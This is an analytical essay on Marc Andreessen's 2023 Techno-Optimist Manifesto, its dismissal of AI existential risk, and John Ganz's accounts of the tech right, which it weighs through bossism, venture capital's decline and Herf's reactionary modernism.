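# John Ganz on Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

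## The manifesto and its case against AI safety

The Techno-Optimist Manifesto is an essay of about 5,000 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He calls for faster development of technology, including artificial intelligence, and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. The term means the risk that something, such as advanced AI, kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. Several technology executives praised the essay. The political writer John Ganz dismissed it, but took it as evidence of why rich technology investors were moving to the right.

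Ganz writes the newsletter *Unpopular Front* and wrote *When the Clock Broke* (2024), a history of the American right in the early 1990s. His background is in political history rather than the AI debate, and he reads the manifesto mainly as a political document. The quality of its reasoning still matters for that reading, because the explanation for why powerful people find an argument convincing depends on whether the argument is good.

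Andreessen grew up in Wisconsin and co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 while at the University of Illinois. He then founded Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started a16z, a venture capital firm. Such firms invest in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Andreessen said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a16z had more than 500 staff by early 2023, which is large for a venture firm but small for a technology company. He also writes essays that have a following. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023), he said he writes them because outsiders called his industry trivial for the first fifteen or twenty years of his career and have called it evil for the last ten.

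### From growth to acceleration

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* consists of short declarative lines, many of which begin with "We believe". Andreessen (2023) starts with growth, writing that societies "grow or die" and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because developed countries are losing population and resource use runs into physical and political limits, he concludes that technology is the only source of growth that can continue forever.

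In defense of markets, Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no central planner can gather the knowledge that buyers and sellers hold, while prices carry it automatically. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value and the rest of society receives the other 98 percent. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, new technology lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money for other things. Their spending creates demand for new products and new jobs, and competition among ideas produces the next round of technology. Andreessen wants people to speed up this loop on purpose, and he defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

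Much of this is textbook economics, stated more forcefully. Oddly, Andreessen wants acceleration in order "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that technological advances speed up further advances. If the law needs activists to fulfil it, it is more a programme than a law, and that need is one reason he writes so much about enemies.

The bigger gap in Andreessen's argument is between technology in general and any particular technology. A society that stops inventing will probably stop growing, as he says, but it doesn't follow that slowing one invention for a few years stops growth, or that every invention is worth developing as fast as possible. He tries to close the gap by claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, even one that technology created. He has good examples, such as vaccines and electric light, but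 the claim assumes that people will still be alive to invent the solution, which they wouldn't be in the worst existential catastrophes.

### "A form of murder"

AI matters especially to Andreessen because he regards intelligence as the engine of progress. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and lists causes of death that it could fix, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. In the essay's most famous passage, he writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die by blocking the development of AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder".

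Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. His preferred example is nuclear fission. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe.

Andreessen counts the deaths that AI would prevent and leaves out any that it might cause. Suppose, very generously, that AI would have prevented every death on Earth during a one-year pause, roughly 60 million. The world has about 8 billion people, so if the pause lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by *r*, it saves *r* × 8 billion lives in expectation. That exceeds the lives lost to the pause once *r* is greater than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 of a percentage point. With a more realistic figure for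 the lives that a year of extra AI would save, the threshold is much lower. Andreessen's conclusion therefore follows only if the risk is negligible or if slowing down would do nothing to reduce it. Someone who believes either of those things can make a case against a pause, but the case then rests on that belief, and the word "murder" adds nothing to it. If preventable deaths from caution are murder, the same standard applies to preventable deaths from haste.

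One can accept most of the growth argument and still reject the case against AI safety. According to Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements but objected to accelerationism where AI threatens human survival.

### The June essay and Patel's reply

The manifesto contains almost no argument that the risk from AI is small. Andreessen had made that argument four months earlier in a 7,000-word essay. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington.

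In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that living things fight for survival because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific because its believers offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is approaching.

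The toaster argument confuses being alive with pursuing a goal. A chess program is not alive and wants nothing in the human sense, yet it will reliably take your queen if that helps it win. The worry about advanced AI requires only a system that steers effectively towards an outcome its makers did not intend. Andreessen has a better point about testability, because many warnings in 2023 did lack clear thresholds. But his own claim later in the essay that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" is no easier to falsify.

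Much of the rest concerns the motives of people who support AI rules. Borrowing a scheme from the economics of regulation, Andreessen divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from restrictions, as smugglers did from the American ban on alcohol. He counts AI company chiefs who want a government-protected cartel as bootleggers, and he suspects that researchers paid to study the risks are too. He describes the believers as a millenarian cult. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, pointed out that Andreessen never turns the same suspicion on himself, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* (2023), from Point Nine, a venture firm that also invests in AI startups, agrees with everything in the essay about the benefits of AI but still calls itself a rejoinder.

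Andreessen concedes one danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and proposes to address it with existing laws and defensive uses of AI. He thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that February, published a rebuttal on 13 June, a week after the essay. Patel called it "obviously false" that you will completely control any system you build, and said a hacker like Andreessen should know it. He observed that the scientists who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down. He also wrote that much of the harm from China getting to advanced AI first would come from its probable neglect of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If so, the argument about China depends partly on the risk that Andreessen had dismissed. In the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one reader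 replied that an authoritarian government has every reason to want obedient AI. Another defended the "category error" argument and compared rules for AI with regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that eats through the Earth's core. The laser comparison is about how close dangerous systems were in 2023, which is a separate question from whether a lifeless thing can pursue a goal.

According to Wikipedia, Andreessen responded by blocking Patel on Twitter. That account deserves some caution because it describes Patel as answering the October manifesto, which did not yet exist. In the manifesto, Andreessen simply restates the premise Patel had attacked, that people are and "will always be the masters of technology".

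### The enemies list

Near the end of the manifesto, under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades "against technology and against life". He lists twelve names for it, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for investors), "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth".

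Trust and safety teams moderate content on social media, risk managers try to stop banks from failing, and advocates of de-growth want smaller economies. The June essay helps explain why Andreessen grouped existential risk with such different things. Andreessen, who has sat on the board of Facebook (now Meta) since 2008, wrote that he had a "front row seat" in the fights over content moderation, and he concluded that any framework for restricting speech will expand without end. He saw "AI alignment" as the same people starting the same process again. Jacobs thought the analogy failed on the facts, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known prophet of AI doom, is hardly an advocate of speech codes. Even if the analogy were perfect, it would be evidence about the politics of AI rules and not about whether the systems are dangerous.

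Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) singled out the manifesto's opposition to "risk management". That week a New York court was hearing testimony in the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX is a fair example of what happens when a company pursues growth without managing risk. Axios noted that a16z had not invested in it.

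Andreessen writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but he doesn't quite keep to this. His first line, "We are being lied to", implies that someone is lying, and he later names as enemies the "ivory tower" and experts who play God with other people's lives. He says the people who hold the bad ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Friedrich Nietzsche's word for the envy of the weak turned into a morality, and offers to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". He promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. No explanation follows, and his diagnosis makes one seem unnecessary because it treats worry about AI as a condition rather than an argument.

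Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was making the same case without any of this, arguing that safety concerns should not hold up the release of new technology. According to Fortune (2023), which compared the two men that week, his reason was that nobody can settle safety in a laboratory and that public use has to inform it. That claim is open to dispute, but it does at least address safety.

The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto but disputed much of its list of enemies. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), he welcomed an "uncompromising blast" against the gloom of the 2010s and agreed that de-growth is an enemy, but he disagreed with Andreessen about statism, bureaucracy and monopoly. Government money supported the internet, the Human Genome Project and the Covid vaccines, and the transistor came out of Bell Labs, the research arm of a monopoly. Smith also argues that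 if most of an invention's value goes to people other than the inventor, private firms will invent too little and somebody else has to make up the difference. This inference is standard in economics and supports public funding. Andreessen uses the same fact, in the form of Nordhaus's 2 percent figure, to argue that innovation in a market is philanthropic by nature. Smith calls himself an "active" optimist, one who thinks technology usually improves life provided that societies choose the right policies, which on this view includes asking what could go wrong.

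### Effective accelerationism and the "decels"

Andreessen attacks "deceleration" but never uses the word "decel", which people often associate with his side of the argument. Short for "decelerationist", it means someone who wants AI slowed or restricted. The slang belongs to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that a Twitter user posting as Beff Jezos announced in May 2022. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning at a large technology company. The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen was formalising a position that e/acc had already spread. He acknowledged its influence in the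 manifesto's closing list of 56 "patron saints", which begins with the accounts of Beff Jezos and of Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder of e/acc. Land and the Italian Futurist F. T. Marinetti, whose own manifesto Andreessen paraphrases, appear further down.

*Tech Strikes Back* (2024), by the writer Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, is the most sympathetic account of the movement. She describes an industry that lost its confidence after the 2016 election, when politicians and the press began to blame it for much of what had gone wrong. Engineers at big companies came to feel ashamed of their work, and Jezos wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes. She finds it historically strange that AI researchers themselves signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, before the technology had done any demonstrable harm. Inventors usually champion a technology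 while outsiders worry about it. Asparouhova sees accelerationism as an overdue corrective to that mood, though she doesn't claim that it amounts to a programme.

This is a persuasive account of morale, but it doesn't explain why the insiders were afraid. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and a warning from the people who know a technology best may reflect a loss of nerve or may be evidence of real danger. Asparouhova also shows that e/acc's founders were more careful on this point than their admirer Andreessen. Bayeslord complained about posts claiming that e/acc opposed alignment research, and called "reliability engineering" valuable work, while Andreessen makes no exception for such work.

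## Ganz's response: a manifesto from an industry in decline

Thirteen days after the manifesto appeared, Ganz (2023) called it "truly unreadable dreck" in *Reading, Watching 10.29.23*, part of a newsletter feature in which he tells paying subscribers what he has been reading and watching. He sent readers to Max Read and Ezra Klein, who had already parsed it. In the opening, the only public part of the post, he asks why a man in Andreessen's position would write such a thing, and he takes his answer from Read, who thought that venture capital was in trouble. He does not discuss AI risk there, or dispute the manifesto's growth argument or its passage about murder.

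Read is a journalist who writes a technology newsletter. Ganz quoted Read's diagnosis and said he really liked the idea that "some kind of problem in the process of accumulation" had set all this off. In other words, investors were finding it harder to make money, and this changed their politics. Ganz called this the "Objectively Correct Historical Materialist explanation", after Marx's view that economic conditions shape ideas. The capital letters are a joke, but the endorsement seems sincere, because he added that he had been fumbling towards a similar notion.

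### Read's explanation

Observational Epidemiology's *Following up on yesterday's post* (2023) quotes at length from an article by Read. Read begins by noting that Andreessen published the essay "It's Time to Build" in April 2020 and ended the manifesto with the same slogan three and a half years later. He asks what Andreessen had built in between, and answers that a16z had put tens of millions of dollars into a video game that Read calls a Ponzi scheme and into a company selling NFTs of cartoon apes. The blog adds larger commitments from 2022, including a $4.5 billion cryptocurrency fund, the firm's biggest up to then, and about $350 million for a housing venture from Adam Neumann, the founder of WeWork.

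Read explains the manifesto partly as marketing. Venture firms compete for startups, and he thinks a text like this appeals to the young right-wingers who tend to run defence and surveillance companies. Ganz picked up Read's other, broader explanation. After a decade of failures and embarrassments, Read argues, people no longer saw venture investing as credible. Workers had meanwhile gained bargaining power, and economists were warming to industrial policy, in which the government steers money to chosen industries, as a better source of growth than investors acting on their own. An investor who sees this may move his money from software platforms and crypto into companies that sell to the government, because the government pays reliably. He may also "grumble about all the people holding him back", as Andreessen does in the manifesto on this reading.

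The change of strategy follows from the loss of credibility, but the grumbling follows less clearly, since investors also complain about regulators in good years.

Read's main example is "American Dynamism", the practice at Andreessen's firm, a16z, that backs companies which, in the firm's words, "support the national interest". The firm counts companies in aerospace, defence, public safety, education, housing and manufacturing among them. Its website held up the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as landmarks of American dynamism, and Read points out that both were highly centralised government programmes. Praising them is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's case against central planning. Selling drones to an army is consistent with a belief in free markets, because national defence is the standard example of a good that markets undersupply. Praise for Apollo is harder to defend,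 because officials chose the goal, set the budget and picked the contractors.

Government customers are not in themselves a sign of decay, though. The political scientist Henry Farrell recalls in *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*, published in Programmable Mutter, that a Lockheed missile plant was the Valley's biggest employer for decades, and that the chipmaker Fairchild sold its early silicon chips for the Apollo rocket and for nuclear missiles. One of Farrell's readers suggested a pattern that supports Read's argument. Venture funding froze after the dotcom crash of 2000, and startups then found government money for surveillance work after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When cheap money ran out again in late 2022, the Valley's spokesmen went back to talking about defence. Two episodes don't prove much, as the reader more or less admitted, but their timing fits the argument.

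*Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that American Dynamism received only $1.176 billion of the $15 billion a16z had just raised, or under 8 percent. Some of the firm's other funds may also back defence companies, but on these figures government contracting has supplemented the old business rather than replaced it.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the "class fraction"

Ganz had been fumbling towards a similar idea since March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank held startups' cash and had invested much of it in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and the startups began to withdraw money because less venture funding was coming in. According to The Nation's *Silicon Valley Learns to Love Socialism for the Rich*, federal insurance covered less than 10 percent of the deposits, so every depositor had a reason to withdraw early. Regulators seized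 the bank on Friday 10 March and promised by Sunday to repay all depositors in full. The investor David Sacks had tweeted the previous October that taxpayers didn't owe any company support, but on the day of the seizure he demanded that officials "Stop the crisis NOW".

Ganz wrote at the time that the panic and some investors' interest in authoritarian politics had the same cause, "a fear of the declining social dominance of this particular class fraction". In Marxist usage, a class fraction is a part of a class with its own interests. Here it means venture investors, who are part of the class that owns capital. He reasoned that much of what these investors had created was now dull infrastructure that could no longer earn the fabulous returns it once did, so they had turned cautious and wanted to hold on to what they had. "There's still a lot of capital, but a lot less venture," he wrote,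 and he suggested that Silicon Valley, which was then laying off workers, might lay off its capitalists.

This passage conflates a loss of money with a loss of standing. Ganz's reasons concern returns, but the fear he describes is about social rank, and an industry can lose either without the other. There is good evidence that investors felt the loss of rank. In *Lessons from the Silicon Valley Bank bailout*, Read described them tweeting that weekend about how many people hated them, and asking whether the public would be kinder if they were farmers. When Sam Altman made the same complaint, Ganz replied that the government had let many farmers' banks fail in the 1980s and 1990s. Read thought the investors had misjudged their position, because most people were not following the story. But the feeling was older than the slump, since the decade of being called evil that Andreessen complained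 of in 2023 began in about 2013, early in a long boom.

The bank run also raises a doubt about the "class" in "class fraction." The Nation's *A Death in the Valley* drew the opposite conclusion from it, that venture capitalists have no class solidarity. Whereas the banker J. P. Morgan locked his fellow bankers in a library during the panic of 1907 until they agreed on a rescue, an unnamed investor told the *Financial Times* in 2023, "If you're going to panic, panic first." The criticism is fair if Ganz means a group that acts together. But his argument requires only a group with the same things to lose, and by the weekend many of the people who had failed to save the bank were calling for the same bailout.

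### Bossism

A year earlier, in his April 2022 essay "The Emerging Tech-Lash", Ganz had offered a different account that does not depend on the industry's decline. He described an ideology taking shape among men such as Musk, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel. He called it bossism, the belief that a natural elite of owners should rule their firms, and society, without challenge. Charlie Warzel quoted the essay that June in an *Atlantic* article, which Low (2022) reposted in *Why Silicon Valley Is Again Becoming Infamous For Bad Leadership*. Ganz summarised bossism as "bosses on top". He thought these men wanted to reproduce the well-ordered company on a larger scale, with managers and workers "all happily coordinated and cooperating" and without unions, social movements, moralising professionals or interfering federal agencies.

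In this theory, the activist employees, union organisers and regulators who limit what an owner can do with his company also oppose him at elections. Firing dissenters therefore both saves money and weakens a political enemy. A government hostile to unions and regulators is good for business and affirms the owner's idea of who should be in charge.

The term "bossism" reached a wide audience through Musk. In *Musk's style has fans among some tech bosses*, a *New York Times* column, Roose (2022) tried to explain why executives admired how Musk ran Twitter when it was going badly by almost any measure. In under two months, Musk had fired more than half the staff, scared off major advertisers and made the remaining employees attest that they were "extremely hard core". Several a16z partners tweeted their admiration. The firm had also put $400 million into the takeover, so some of the applause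 may have been self-interest. Roose attributed the rest to bossism, the belief that those who build and run tech companies had given up too much power to their workers and needed to take it back. Many of Musk's admirers, he wrote, held a "more straightforward, business-school kind of bossism", concerned with costs, perks and getting people back to the office.

In *Reading, Watching 12.17*, Ganz (2022) was pleased with Roose's column but objected that it introduced the business-school bossists with a "But", as though they were an exception. Ganz answered that the economic and political motives of this class are "intertwined and mutually reinforcing". He is probably right about Andreessen, who moves between the two in a single paragraph. As a claim about bosses in general, it is too broad, because it would make any round of layoffs political. Someone can want a smaller payroll without objecting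 to federal agencies. One of Roose's interviewees, the venture capitalist Roy Bahat, had criticised some of Musk's moves and still found Twitter a useful "natural experiment" in what executives could get away with.

As other journalists took up the idea of bossism, they narrowed it to a management style. Warzel applied it to Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who responded to an anonymous petition against three of his executives with a series of tweets inviting doubters to quit. Hetzner (2022), in *Wealthy elites are cheering Musk's tyrannical management style at Twitter*, wrote about managers who hoped to use a coming recession to end a brief period of employee power. Later, Hightower, in *How Detestable Can Corporate Bosses Be?*, used the word to mean roughly being horrible to staff. By then, journalists had mostly dropped Ganz's claim about the wider society,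 which is the part that bears on the manifesto.

A reader commenting at Unpopular Front (2022) made a better objection than any of the journalists. The reader argued that the new right's energy came from the alt-right, a chaotic popular movement, and that the rich were following it and repackaging its ideas. That may well be true of the slogans, but it doesn't explain why these particular rich men wanted them.

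### What happened when the money came back

Venture capital was in decline when Ganz and Read were writing. Venture investment had dropped from nearly $330 billion in 2021 to $225.5 billion in 2022, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Software Has Beaten The World* (2023), and was heading for about $140 billion in 2023. The money that venture firms raise from backers such as pension funds and endowments kept falling through 2025. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports that American firms raised nearly $223 billion in 2022, $101.3 billion in 2024 and $66.1 billion in 2025, the weakest year since 2017.

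Then investment in AI took off. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a joint report from a data company and the industry's trade association, puts American venture investment in 2025 within 8 percent of the 2021 record. In the first nine months of 2026 it reached $515.8 billion, roughly 44 percent more than in all of 2021 (NVCA, 2026). (That percentage implies about $358 billion for 2021, more than earlier counts.) Andreessen's own firm closed $7.2 billion of new funds in April 2024, according to Cooley's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026), and raised twice that, $15 billion, in January 2026. Horowitz said the later sum was more than 18 percent of all the venture money raised in the United States in 2025.

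The industry's slump can't be the main cause of its shift to the right if the shift came before the slump and outlasted it. The journalist Jacob Silverman told Krugman in *Gilded Rage* that Thiel had moved to the right before 2020, and Ganz was already describing the industry's politics in April 2022, a few months after its best year yet. Andreessen's politics did not soften as the money returned. He endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen's Manifesto for Rule by the Few* (2025) reported that he had spent the following year invoking the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's theory that a small group ends up ruling every organisation.

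Read's thesis can be partly defended because the recovery is very lopsided. AI companies took 82.7 percent of the money invested in the first nine months of 2026. That leaves about $89 billion for everything else, a slower pace than the entire market managed in 2023, which was a bad year. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter, so much of the new wealth exists on paper, and the number of first-time venture funds was on course to be the lowest in a decade. Farrell had explained in 2024 that AI is awkward for venture capital because a startup can't afford to train a leading model and so depends on the giants that can. The old business of finding future giants while they are small startups may therefore still be in decline. But Andreessen runs one of the winning firms, and if decline were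 driving the politics, the managers who can't raise a fund should be the loudest.

Ganz did say "trigger", and a trigger doesn't have to last. Perhaps the slump pushed investors to the right, and new friends and habits kept them there. In that case decline doesn't explain why they stayed, and the April 2022 essay is still too early to fit this account.

Bossism fits these dates better because it depends on who controls a company, not on how much the company earns. Roose's bosses believed that a boom and a shortage of talent had forced them to give in to their staff. They resented this, and the downturn gave them the chance to stop. Andreessen tells a similar story. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, he said that "the kids turned on capitalism" and came out as some version of radical Marxists. Bossism also helps explain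 the manifesto's odd list of enemies. "Trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" are all jobs inside companies, held by people paid to tell the boss no. Falling returns would not explain why the manifesto singles them out.

However, a theory that fits both boom and bust is hard to disprove. It does suggest that owners should calm down once they regain control of their companies. The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 gave them back much of that control, but Andreessen did not calm down. Ganz could reply that owners still had regulators and social movements to fight. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve workers. It argues that men like Andreessen, Musk and Thiel believe they have superior judgement, which venture investing rewards richly and politics tends to punish. That overlaps with bossism's idea of a natural elite, and it may fit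 Andreessen better than the conflict with employees does. Musk had thousands of Twitter staff to subdue, whereas Andreessen's firm is small and makes its money by picking successful companies.

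## Reactionary modernism and the comparison with Italian Futurism

Bossism leaves out technology, so it could describe a mill owner of the 1890s as easily as a software billionaire. Ganz borrowed a concept from Jeffrey Herf, an American historian of Nazi Germany, to explain why the new right in Silicon Valley cared so much about machines. Herf's book *Reactionary Modernism* (1984) deals with German writers and engineers who wanted modern technology without liberal democracy. Ganz applied the idea to Peter Thiel in 2022 and, in mid-2023, to the "tech right", the founders and investors who have taken up right-wing politics since about 2020. The theory fits Andreessen's manifesto less well than one of its quotations suggests. A few months after Ganz wrote about the tech right, Andreessen quoted an Italian poet who had helped to found Fascism, which made the theory look prophetic.

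### Herf's concept

Many German conservatives of the early twentieth century distrusted machines. They valued *Kultur*, the inner life of a people, over *Zivilisation*, the rational and commercial world of the West, and they considered technology part of *Zivilisation*. The reactionary modernists Herf studied treated it as part of *Kultur*. In a passage Ganz quoted at Unpopular Front, Herf writes that conservatives had spoken of technology or culture, while the reactionary modernists taught the German right to speak of technology *and* culture. The reactionary modernists included Oswald Spengler, who predicted the West's decline; the jurist Carl Schmitt; the writer Ernst Jünger; the philosopher Martin Heidegger; and some obscure engineers.

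Jacobin's *Donald Trump's Reactionary Futurism* (2025) quotes Herf's short definition of reactionary modernism, which combines "great enthusiasm for modern technology" with hostility to Enlightenment thought and to liberal democracy, both its ideals and the bodies that put them into practice. The definition requires both, so a liberal who is enthusiastic about technology does not meet it.

These thinkers also reconciled their hatred of capitalism with their love of what its factories made by splitting capitalism in two. They saw the inventor and the engineer as creative and German, and the merchant and the banker as parasitic and Jewish. They wanted a revolution from the right that would put the state above the market and build a new national order. Writing in 1945, Thomas Mann called the result "a highly technological romanticism". Ganz recalled that line when he introduced *Talking to Jeffrey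 Herf about Reactionary Modernism*, his podcast interview with Herf for Unpopular Front.

Herf calls reactionary modernism an "ideal typical" concept, meaning a simplified model that no thinker need match completely. None of the thinkers he describes used the name. Historians and sociologists commonly work this way, but it makes the concept easy to stretch, because someone who matches half of the model can still look like an example of it.

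### Ganz on Thiel

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir and was an early investor in Facebook. In July 2022, Ganz wrote in *The Enigma of Peter Thiel*, published in Unpopular Front, that "Peter Thiel is a fascist". He cited Thiel's 2009 statement, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", and his proposal to fight terrorism by secretly coordinating intelligence services outside the usual checks and balances. He also cited Thiel's funding of populist candidates and his long friendship with Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with something like a corporate monarchy.

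Ganz used the historian Alexander De Grand's idea of "hyphenated fascism" to answer the objection that Thiel is a libertarian, while fascists worship the state. Mussolini's movement began with Futurist artists and radical trade unionists, then took in conservatives, Catholics, technocrats and industrialists, and each group expected the regime to carry out its own programme. A businessman could join for labour peace and government contracts. The history is sound, but if fascism has no required elements, it is hard to say what evidence would show that Thiel is not a fascist.

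Herf's concept is narrower, and Ganz turned to it in a follow-up post at Unpopular Front. He had reread "The Straussian Moment", an essay Thiel wrote in 2004, and noticed that Thiel closed one argument with lines from Spengler, quoted in German. They come from the end of *The Decline of the West*, where Spengler predicts that a new "Caesarism" will replace democracy and the rule of money. Thiel also discusses Schmitt, more warily. Ganz thought Thiel fitted Herf's tradition "very well", given his complaints about stalled technology and his low opinion of democracy. Ganz's case is strong here, because Thiel was quoting authors Herf wrote about.

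In the 1990s, Paul Leslie and Thiel belonged to a Stanford reading group led by René Girard, a French theorist of imitation and scapegoating. Leslie's *From Philosophy to Power*, published in the magazine *Salmagundi*, praises a podcast on which Ganz discussed Girard and the new right, but calls its suggestion that Girard's ideas caused Thiel's politics "unconvincing". Leslie thinks Thiel distorted Girard's ideas, helped by another mentor, the campus minister Robert Hamerton-Kelly, who took a much darker view of human violence.

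Leslie's objection concerns Girard, not the Spengler quotation. He too treats the 2004 essay as the clearest view of what Thiel wants. Still, people often turn to books to support what they already believe. A reader of Ganz's follow-up had made the point more bluntly, saying that Thiel's ideas are partly an image that helps him as an investor. The reader noted that Thiel has defended privacy but invested in Clearview AI, a company that destroys it. Ganz does not appear to have replied to Leslie, but he had already published an essay that depends less on what anyone had read.

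### "Blood and the Machine"

Unpopular Front's *Blood and the Machine* dates from about June 2023, judging by the events Ganz mentions, such as Elon Musk's endorsement of Ron DeSantis and Tucker Carlson's Twitter video about the Ukrainian president, so it came before the manifesto. Andreessen is named only in a quotation from Richard Hanania, a right-wing writer whom Ganz calls an open racist. Hanania lists Andreessen with Thiel and the investor Balaji Srinivasan as "openly right-wing pundits". Ganz does not discuss Andreessen's ideas in the piece.

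Hanania, who was celebrating the tech right, described its ideology with the acronym TESCREAL, which he had borrowed from two of its critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a family of movements concerned with remaking human beings, building superintelligent machines, settling space, reasoning better, doing the most good and protecting the distant future. Ganz called the acronym "awful" and proposed reactionary modernism instead. His label shifts the focus from what the tech right expects of the future to who it thinks should be in charge of it.

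Ganz begins with the combination that excited Hanania, a belief in natural inequality, often on biological grounds, and a belief in technological progress. Religious traditionalists do not usually believe in technological progress, but the Germans Herf describes held both beliefs. Ganz then says that technology may serve a hierarchical society, or a hierarchical society may serve technology, as the "correct pathway to unfettered progress". The second version is closer to accelerationism, because someone who cares only about speed might accept hierarchy to get it.

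Ganz then draws on the Marxist historian Moishe Postone to try to explain why antisemitism and "race science" kept turning up in the same circles. Marx distinguished a product's use value, what it is good for, from its exchange value, what it sells for. Postone argued that modern antisemites mistake the useful, tangible side of capitalism for the whole of healthy production and blame the abstract, mobile, financial side on Jews. They see both race and machinery as solid and real, so they can worship the two together. Ganz took his title from Postone's phrase "blood and the machine", and he saw the old division returning as "the Thiels and Musks vs. the Soroses".

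Finally, Ganz argues that the return of so many old themes at once points to a cause on "a deeper level than the mere proclivities of the individuals involved". He left the question "Why now?" for another time. One possible answer is Read's account of venture capital's decline, which Ganz endorsed that October.

The last step is the weakest. Ganz calls the revival "apparently accidental and spontaneous", but he has already said that its leaders are "more or less aware of this lineage" and that Thiel knows his Schmitt and Spengler. If Thiel revived these ideas after reading about them, we don't need a hidden social force to explain it. Musk is better evidence, since Ganz thinks he stumbled into the same position without reading much. Postone's division also fits venture capitalists awkwardly. They may think of themselves as builders, but they are financiers who make their living by buying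 shares in what other people build.

Ganz also includes the "rationalist community", an online movement devoted to clear thinking in which much of the worry about AI risk took shape. He links it to the "utopia of the totally mechanized body", a phrase from the cultural theorist Klaus Theweleit, and mentions some "postrationalists" who have taken up the occult. This evidence is thin, since Ganz doesn't show that rationalists reject democracy, which Herf's definition requires, and many of them fear the machines he implies they worship. His category includes both Andreessen and the people whose warnings Andreessen put on his list of enemies, so it can't explain their disagreement about AI, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down.

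### One word changed

In a section of the manifesto headed "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" and gives three sentences in quotation marks without naming their author. The sentences, which begin with "Beauty exists only in struggle", come from point 7 of Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto* (1909). They are closer to a quotation than a paraphrase, since Andreessen changes only one word of the English translation that his wording follows. Where Marinetti writes that "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", Andreessen replaces "Poetry" with "Technology".

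Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) concludes that "tech has become the new Futurist poetry". Replacing poetry with technology changes the meaning. Marinetti was advising artists, and a violent poem need not hurt anybody. He admired machines chiefly as subjects for writing, above all the roaring motor car, which he thought more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, a famous Greek statue. Andreessen wants the machines themselves to carry out the assault. He also keeps the line that every masterpiece has "an aggressive character", which was a theory of art in 1909 but is hard to apply to a technology such as a vaccine.

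The borrowing may go further than one paragraph. Andreessen says he believes in "the eros of the train, the car, the electric light, the skyscraper". Marinetti describes his friends caressing the breasts of their cars, and he ends his eleven points with "great-breasted locomotives" and aeroplanes.

But Andreessen left out much of Marinetti's manifesto. In points 9 and 10 Marinetti glorifies war as "the only cure for the world", declares "contempt for woman" and promises to demolish museums and fight feminism. Andreessen takes nearly the opposite view of war. He says the "ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies.

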